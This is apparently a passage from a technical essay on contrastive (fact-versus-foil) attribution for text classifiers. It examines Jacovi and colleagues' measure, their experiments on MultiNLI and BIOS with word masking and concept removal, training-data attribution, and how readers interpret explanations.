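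The measure ignores all other classes. If the two probabilities had fallen to 0.2 and 0.1, the share would still be 0.67 and the effect zero, even though most of the probability would have moved from the two legal professions to other classes. This is reasonable for the question "why paralegal rather than attorney?", but an effect of zero doesn't show that the factor was irrelevant to the label.

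The softmax formula gives another way to write the share. If u is the row of W for the fact minus the row for the foil, then u · h is the fact's lead in logits, and

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·h))

This curve is steep near a tie and almost flat far from one. When the lead falls from 1 to 0, the share drops by 0.23, but when it falls from 6 to 5, the share drops by only 0.004. Effects therefore look larger when the foil is a close competitor, even if the intervention moves the logits by the same amount. This matters for most of the results below, because Jacovi and colleagues use the measure to rank foils as well as factors.

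### What the projection is for

Since the share depends on h only through u · h, everything in h that is perpendicular to u is irrelevant to the choice between the two classes. Jacovi and colleagues discard it with a projection:

C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u

Multiplying both sides by u gives u · C(h) = u · h, so the lead and the share stay the same. For example, let h be (3, 1), and let the rows of W be (1, 1) for paralegal, (1, 0) for attorney and (0.5, 0) for surgeon. Then u is (0, 1) and C(h) is (0, 1).

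| | Paralegal | Attorney | Surgeon | Paralegal's share against attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | |
| Logits after | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Probabilities before | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Probabilities after | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.73 |

A footnote in the paper claims that the projection leaves the two logits themselves unchanged, but strictly it preserves only their difference.

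In most of their experiments, Jacovi and colleagues remove a factor, then apply the projection, then calculate the effect. By the algebra above, the projection can't alter any effect calculated this way, so the contrast with the foil comes entirely from the measure.

The projection is useful for other things. The direction u can be compared with the direction of a concept, which shows whether the concept counts towards the fact or the foil. The projection can also serve as an intervention by itself, to find out how much of the whole prediction depends on the contrast between two classes. For this purpose, Jacovi and colleagues compare all the probabilities before and after it with a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence:

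D = Σ (p − q) log(p/q)

D is zero if nothing changes, and 0.23 in the example. For biographies that the classifier labelled attorney, D averaged 2.195 with paralegal as the foil and 0.528 with DJ. Keeping only what separates attorneys from DJs preserves much more of the prediction than keeping only what separates them from paralegals. One likely reason is that the direction from DJ to attorney also separates attorneys from most other professions. The direction from paralegal to attorney contains little of what makes a text legal.

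### A test with planted words

Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the measure finds the right words by planting words in MultiNLI. They put "Indeed," before every hypothesis that the premise entails and "Though," before all the others, then trained a classifier on the result. The planted words separate entailment from the other two labels but don't help distinguish contradiction from neutral. They trained two more classifiers in the same way, one with words that singled out contradiction and one with words that singled out neutral. All three scored above 97%, compared with 90.1% for the ordinary classifier, so they evidently used the planted words.

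The researchers then masked each word of the hypothesis in turn. If the class with the planted word was the fact or the foil, that word should have the largest effect, and otherwise some other word should. On a random sample of 1,000 pairs, this held in 98.45% of cases for entailment, 96.9% for contradiction and 96.1% for neutral. The measure also distinguished the right foil from the other one. The average effect of masking the planted word was 0.017 to 0.106 when the foil was the class with that word, and below 0.008 with the other foil.

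These effects are small for a word that reveals the label. The classifier can usually also infer the label from the meaning of the sentences, especially since Jacovi and colleagues masked the planted word in 10% of the training data to keep such inputs in distribution. The ranking is right, but the size of the effect understates how much the classifier uses the word, as it does for any clue that has a substitute. The test also favours masking, because ordinary words were not masked during this training, and it does not assess the removal of concepts.

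### Whether a foil changes the choice of words

With real texts, the foil sometimes changes which words have the largest effect. One biography describes a medical student who loses a patient, and the classifier wrongly labelled its subject a physician instead of a surgeon. The phrase with the largest effect was "top medicine" when no foil was used, but "patients died" when the foil was surgeon. Jacovi and colleagues point out that surgeons study medicine too, so "top medicine" is a poor reason to prefer physician. But for inference pairs, they found that the explanation without a foil usually matched the explanation for one of the foils.

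Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this on a larger scale. They asked people to mark the words in 100 BIOS biographies that explain the person's medical profession, with or without a foil. On average, people marked eight words without a foil and four with one. For a surgeon, the words they left out when given a foil included "medical degree". But people agreed about as much across the two settings as within one, so the shorter lists seem to be mostly subsets of the longer ones.

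They also computed word scores for nine language models, once for the fact's logit and once for its lead over the foil's logit, u · h. The two sets of scores matched the words people marked about equally well. Naming a foil may therefore matter less for words than examples such as "patients died" suggest. However, agreement with people doesn't show which words affected the prediction, and all the foils were other medical professions.

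### Word overlap and negation in inference

For concepts, the foil made a much larger difference. Jacovi and colleagues used nullspace projection to remove word overlap from h. A pair has overlap if every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For pairs labelled entailment, the effect was 0.433 with neutral as the foil and 0.006 with contradiction. A hypothesis with no new words rarely adds new information, so it makes sense that overlap counts against neutral. Influence scores from Han and colleagues also suggested that overlap supports entailment, but the scores came from a classifier that merged neutral and contradiction into one label, so they could not have shown this difference.

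Removing overlap barely affected the classifier's choice between entailment and contradiction, although correlations alone would have suggested a larger effect. The classifier labels 64.4% of the pairs with overlap entailment, 29.2% contradiction and 6.3% neutral. Either it doesn't use overlap to tell entailment from contradiction, or entailment's lead over contradiction is usually so large that removing overlap hardly changes the share. The difference between the foils is also some reassurance about the method, since a projection that simply damaged the representation would probably have affected both.

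That reassurance is missing for the concept Jacovi and colleagues call "hypothesis", which covers whatever allows a classifier to label the pair correctly without the premise. Removing it from a classifier for SNLI had an effect of 0.505 against contradiction and 0.463 against neutral. If the shares started near 0.97, they ended near one half, as one would expect if the edited representations no longer separated the classes at all. On MultiNLI the effects were only −0.005 and −0.031. Jacovi and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger clues in SNLI's hypotheses, but general damage could have contributed.

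Removing negation from h gave inconclusive results. The researchers suspect that the classifier uses negation in earlier layers and that negation is no longer detectable in the last one. They therefore rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand instead, adding a negation without changing the meaning. For instance, "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty". The added negation raised contradiction's share by 0.195 against entailment and by 0.051 against neutral.

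The choice of intervention matters here, since editing the text revealed an effect that editing the last layer had missed. But 0.195 and 0.433 don't show that the classifier relies less on negation than on overlap, because the first number comes from adding a concept to selected texts and the second from removing one from activations. The rewrites also change the meaning a little. A street can be neither crowded nor empty, and in another example "touching each other" became "not far away from each other", which is a weaker claim.

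### Gender as a concept and as a set of words

BIOS allows the closest comparison, because Jacovi and colleagues intervened on gender in two ways. They removed the concept from h by nullspace projection, and separately they masked names and pronouns in the text. Their tables have two pairs of professions in common:

| Fact (share of men) | Foil (share of men) | Gender removed from h | Names and pronouns masked |
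|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal (9%) | Attorney (62%) | 0.804 | 0.105 |
| Nurse (9%) | Physician (47%) | 0.084 | 0.035 |

Both methods rank paralegal and attorney first, and they agree on the direction of the effect. With masking, the sign of the effect shows its direction. With removal, Jacovi and colleagues don't interpret the sign, because the edit erases gender whether the text describes a man or a woman. Instead, they compare the gender direction with u and find that "male" supports attorney over paralegal.

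*Bias in Bios* (2019), the oldest study of this dataset, supports them with a different intervention. It swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he" and deleted first names. Among the errors on men's biographies that the swap corrected, labelling a paralegal as an attorney ranked first. The experiment used a simple classifier whose input records only which words occur in a biography, so the pattern does not depend on RoBERTa or on nullspace projection.

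The sizes are harder to reconcile, since 0.804 is almost eight times 0.105. One possible reason is that masking leaves many signs of gender in place. After *Bias in Bios* deleted first names, pronouns and titles, classifiers could still predict gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, found something similar with RoBERTa. They trained it on biographies without names or gendered terms such as "husband", and measured how much its representations help to compress a list of the subjects' genders. The compression factor fell from 4.12 to 1.70, where 1 would mean that the representations contain no usable information about gender.

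Names also reveal more than gender. *What's in a Name?* (2019) treats names and pronouns in BIOS as signals of both race and gender, and Jacovi and colleagues note that a surname like Azevedo suggests a Portuguese background. Masking therefore removes information beyond gender, although in another respect it removes too little. Removing the extra information would more likely increase the effect of masking than reduce it, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

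Nullspace projection may also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeats the experiments on BERT. Removing grammatical relations by nullspace projection lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.7%. With LEACE, accuracy was still 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for the matching random directions. The apparent importance of grammatical relations, measured by the drop in accuracy, thus fell from 85 points to 7. Gender has only two values, so removing it should take fewer directions, but Jacovi and colleagues report no control with random directions.

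The risk is greatest when the concept and the label are correlated. On four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that nullspace projection removed more of the information needed for the task as that correlation grew. Paralegals and attorneys differ more in gender than the other pairs in the table of largest effects, so removing gender may also have removed some of the information that distinguishes the two jobs.

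The other pairs suggest that gender balance does not fully explain the size of the effect. Removing gender had an effect of 0.225 for professors against teachers, whose shares of men differ by only 14 percentage points, but 0.084 for nurses against physicians, whose shares differ by 38 points. Perhaps the projection removed something else that separates professors from teachers. Or the classifier may be less certain about professors and teachers to begin with, which would put them on the steep part of the curve.

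Surprisingly, an effect of 0.804 also means that removing gender reversed the classifier's ranking of the two professions rather than leaving it undecided. The share can't start above 1, so it must have ended at 0.196 or below, which means odds of at least four to one in favour of attorney. The reversal could be genuine if most paralegals' biographies read like attorneys' apart from the gender cues. The projection could also have deleted other evidence for paralegal.

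The curve also exaggerates the gap. If a biography starts with a lead of 3 logits, a fall of 0.105 in the share corresponds to losing 1.3 logits, and a fall of 0.804 to losing 4.7. The ratio is then less than four to one in logits, compared with almost eight to one in the share.

Even without these problems, the two figures would not be strictly comparable. Masking changes the input to every layer, while the projection changes only the last representation. The masking figures are averages by profession over the development set, and the paper doesn't describe the averaging for removal in the same detail. The 0.804 figure is also the largest of 702 possible combinations of fact and foil, which makes it more likely to be an overestimate. There is good evidence that gender helps this classifier tell paralegals from attorneys, but neither number reliably estimates how much. Repeating both interventions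 on the same biographies, with LEACE and random directions as a check, would considerably narrow the range of plausible estimates.

### Applying the measure to training examples

Jacovi and colleagues did not test training examples, but in principle their measure could be applied to them unchanged. One would take p from the original classifier and q from a classifier trained without the example. If the probabilities of paralegal and attorney went from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.59 and 0.31, paralegal's share of the two would fall from 0.667 to 0.656, an effect of 0.011. However, retraining also changes W, so u has to be computed separately for each classifier.

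Estimates without retraining can use the same contrast. *TRAK* (2023) defines data attribution for any model output the user chooses, which could be the fact's lead over the foil. For generated text, *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) scores training examples by how much they favour a wrong output over its corrected version. It calls the contrast unnecessary for classification with few classes, because raising the probability of one class must lower that of the other. That holds for two classes, but with three, an example could raise the probability of entailment, lower that of neutral and leave contradiction unchanged, much as overlap does in Jacovi and colleagues' results.

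The harder problem is deciding what to compare. A biography may have sixty words, while the training split of BIOS has 258,370 biographies. One word will nearly always have a larger effect than one training example, but this reflects the size of the units more than the importance of words. Comparing groups would be fairer, but no obvious number of training examples corresponds to one pronoun. There is also no typical number of examples whose removal changes a decision. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) used one method to search for such examples on simple classifiers. Removing the examples it found and retraining flipped 76% of the predictions for film reviews with BERT features, but only 12% for essays with bag-of-words features, which ignore word order.

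The effects of words and training examples also aren't shares of a fixed total, because both can belong to the same causal chain. If masking "She" and removing the biographies that taught the classifier to use it each had an effect of 0.1, it would be wrong to add the effects to get 0.2 or to ask whether the word or the biographies were the real cause.

A more informative experiment would change the training data and see whether the effect of a word or concept changes. Orgad and colleagues came close to this when they removed biographies until every profession had equal numbers of women and men, then trained RoBERTa on the rest. The correlation between the classifier's advantage for women in a profession and the share of women in it was 0.76 with the full data and 0.32 with the balanced data. The removed biographies, as a group, had therefore contributed to the classifier's use of gender.

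Retraining only the last layer brought the correlation back to 0.70. The encoder had evidently still represented gender, and balancing the data had mainly changed how the last layer used it, which a list of influential biographies could not have shown.

### Shared techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that researchers should stop treating such methods as separate fields. They compare attribution to input features, to training data and to components of the network, such as neurons or attention heads, and find the same few techniques in all three:

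| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one and measure the effect | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use first derivatives | Gradient times input | Dot product of gradients | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The parallels extend to failures, such as duplicates hiding each other's effects, so a remedy for one kind of factor is worth trying on another. For example, second derivatives are already used for input features and training data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using them for components too.

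Methods that use the same mathematics can still go wrong for different reasons. Errors in masking experiments usually come from the placeholder, and errors in retraining experiments usually come from random variation between runs. Masking one word in a fixed classifier gives the same result every time, so this simplest method for words is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' claim that all three kinds of attribution give inconsistent results across random seeds.

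Their third category also differs from concepts, since a concept such as gender can be spread over many neurons, and a neuron can respond to several concepts. Still, the results on BIOS fit their point that input features may not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, even when an analysis of its internals does. They recommend using the kinds of attribution together and studying when they contradict each other. The gap between 0.105 and 0.804 is such a contradiction, and explaining it required knowledge of the particular interventions, not of what those interventions have in common.

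Another way to make the kinds of factor comparable is to design the model for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that traces each output to input tokens, concepts and training data. It is trained to fill in masked tokens, so a missing word is a normal input. Before the output layer, the model splits its representation into known concepts, from a library of more than 33,000, and a remainder. Each logit is exactly the sum of their contributions, so the difference between the logits of a fact and a foil should split up in the same way.

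This removes two of the difficulties in Jacovi and colleagues' comparison, the strange masked text and the uncertain projection. The unit named "gender" may still respond to other things as well. The link to training data is weaker than the other two links, because the model retrieves *similar* training data, and similarity predicted the effects of retraining poorly in Li and colleagues' tests. The claims about the model come from the company that built it.

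### How people read each kind of explanation

Two explanations with the same measured effect can leave a reader with different beliefs. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people understand a classifier's behaviour much as they understand a person's. People look for something in the world that influenced the classifier, how the classifier represented it, and an alternative case in which the outcome would have been different. If an explanation leaves out one of these, readers fill it in themselves and may guess wrong.

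Words, concepts and training examples each leave out different information. Highlighting "Mexican" in a restaurant review shows readers which word mattered but not whether the network treats it as a country or a type of food. Naming a concept doesn't show which part of the input triggered it. If readers are told that a network detected whiskers in a picture of a cat, they will assume that it responded to the cat's whiskers, but it might have responded to blades of grass. With training examples, readers have to guess what the example and the input have in common. If a picture of a tiger influenced the label "carnivore" for a cat, the reason could be that both have stripes or that both belong to the cat family.

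In the paralegal example, a reader who sees "She" highlighted may assume that the network uses the pronoun as a sign of gender, when it might use it to keep track of who did what. If the explanation gives only the concept "gender", the reader may assume that the network relied on pronouns, when the cue might have been a women's college. Giving both the word and the concept would resolve these ambiguities, as long as someone has checked that masking the pronoun changes the network's representation of gender.

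The 2022 paper counts an explanation as successful if the reader's beliefs don't conflict with the classifier's later behaviour, and treats faithfulness as useful but not necessary. This standard is stricter than it sounds if readers can test their beliefs on new inputs, as the paper recommends. Without such tests, a wrong explanation could pass because nobody encountered a case that contradicts it. The paper's account is theoretical and uses invented examples rather than experiments on readers.

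The few experiments with readers partly support the idea that each kind of explanation leaves a gap. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested whether people can make sense of a word that predicts the opposite of what they would expect. Without help, they judged the sentiment correctly 50% of the time and treated the word as the model should 25% of the time. Examples alone did not significantly improve their judgments of sentiment, and patterns alone did not significantly improve their use of the word. They did best when shown either one together with the word's distribution across labels. Similarly, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influential reviews helped people much more when the important words were highlighted.

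The evidence for concepts is less clear. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that people could almost always tell from TCAV scores whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. But Kim and colleagues' original study showed participants only saliency maps, so this claim needs support from a separate experiment.
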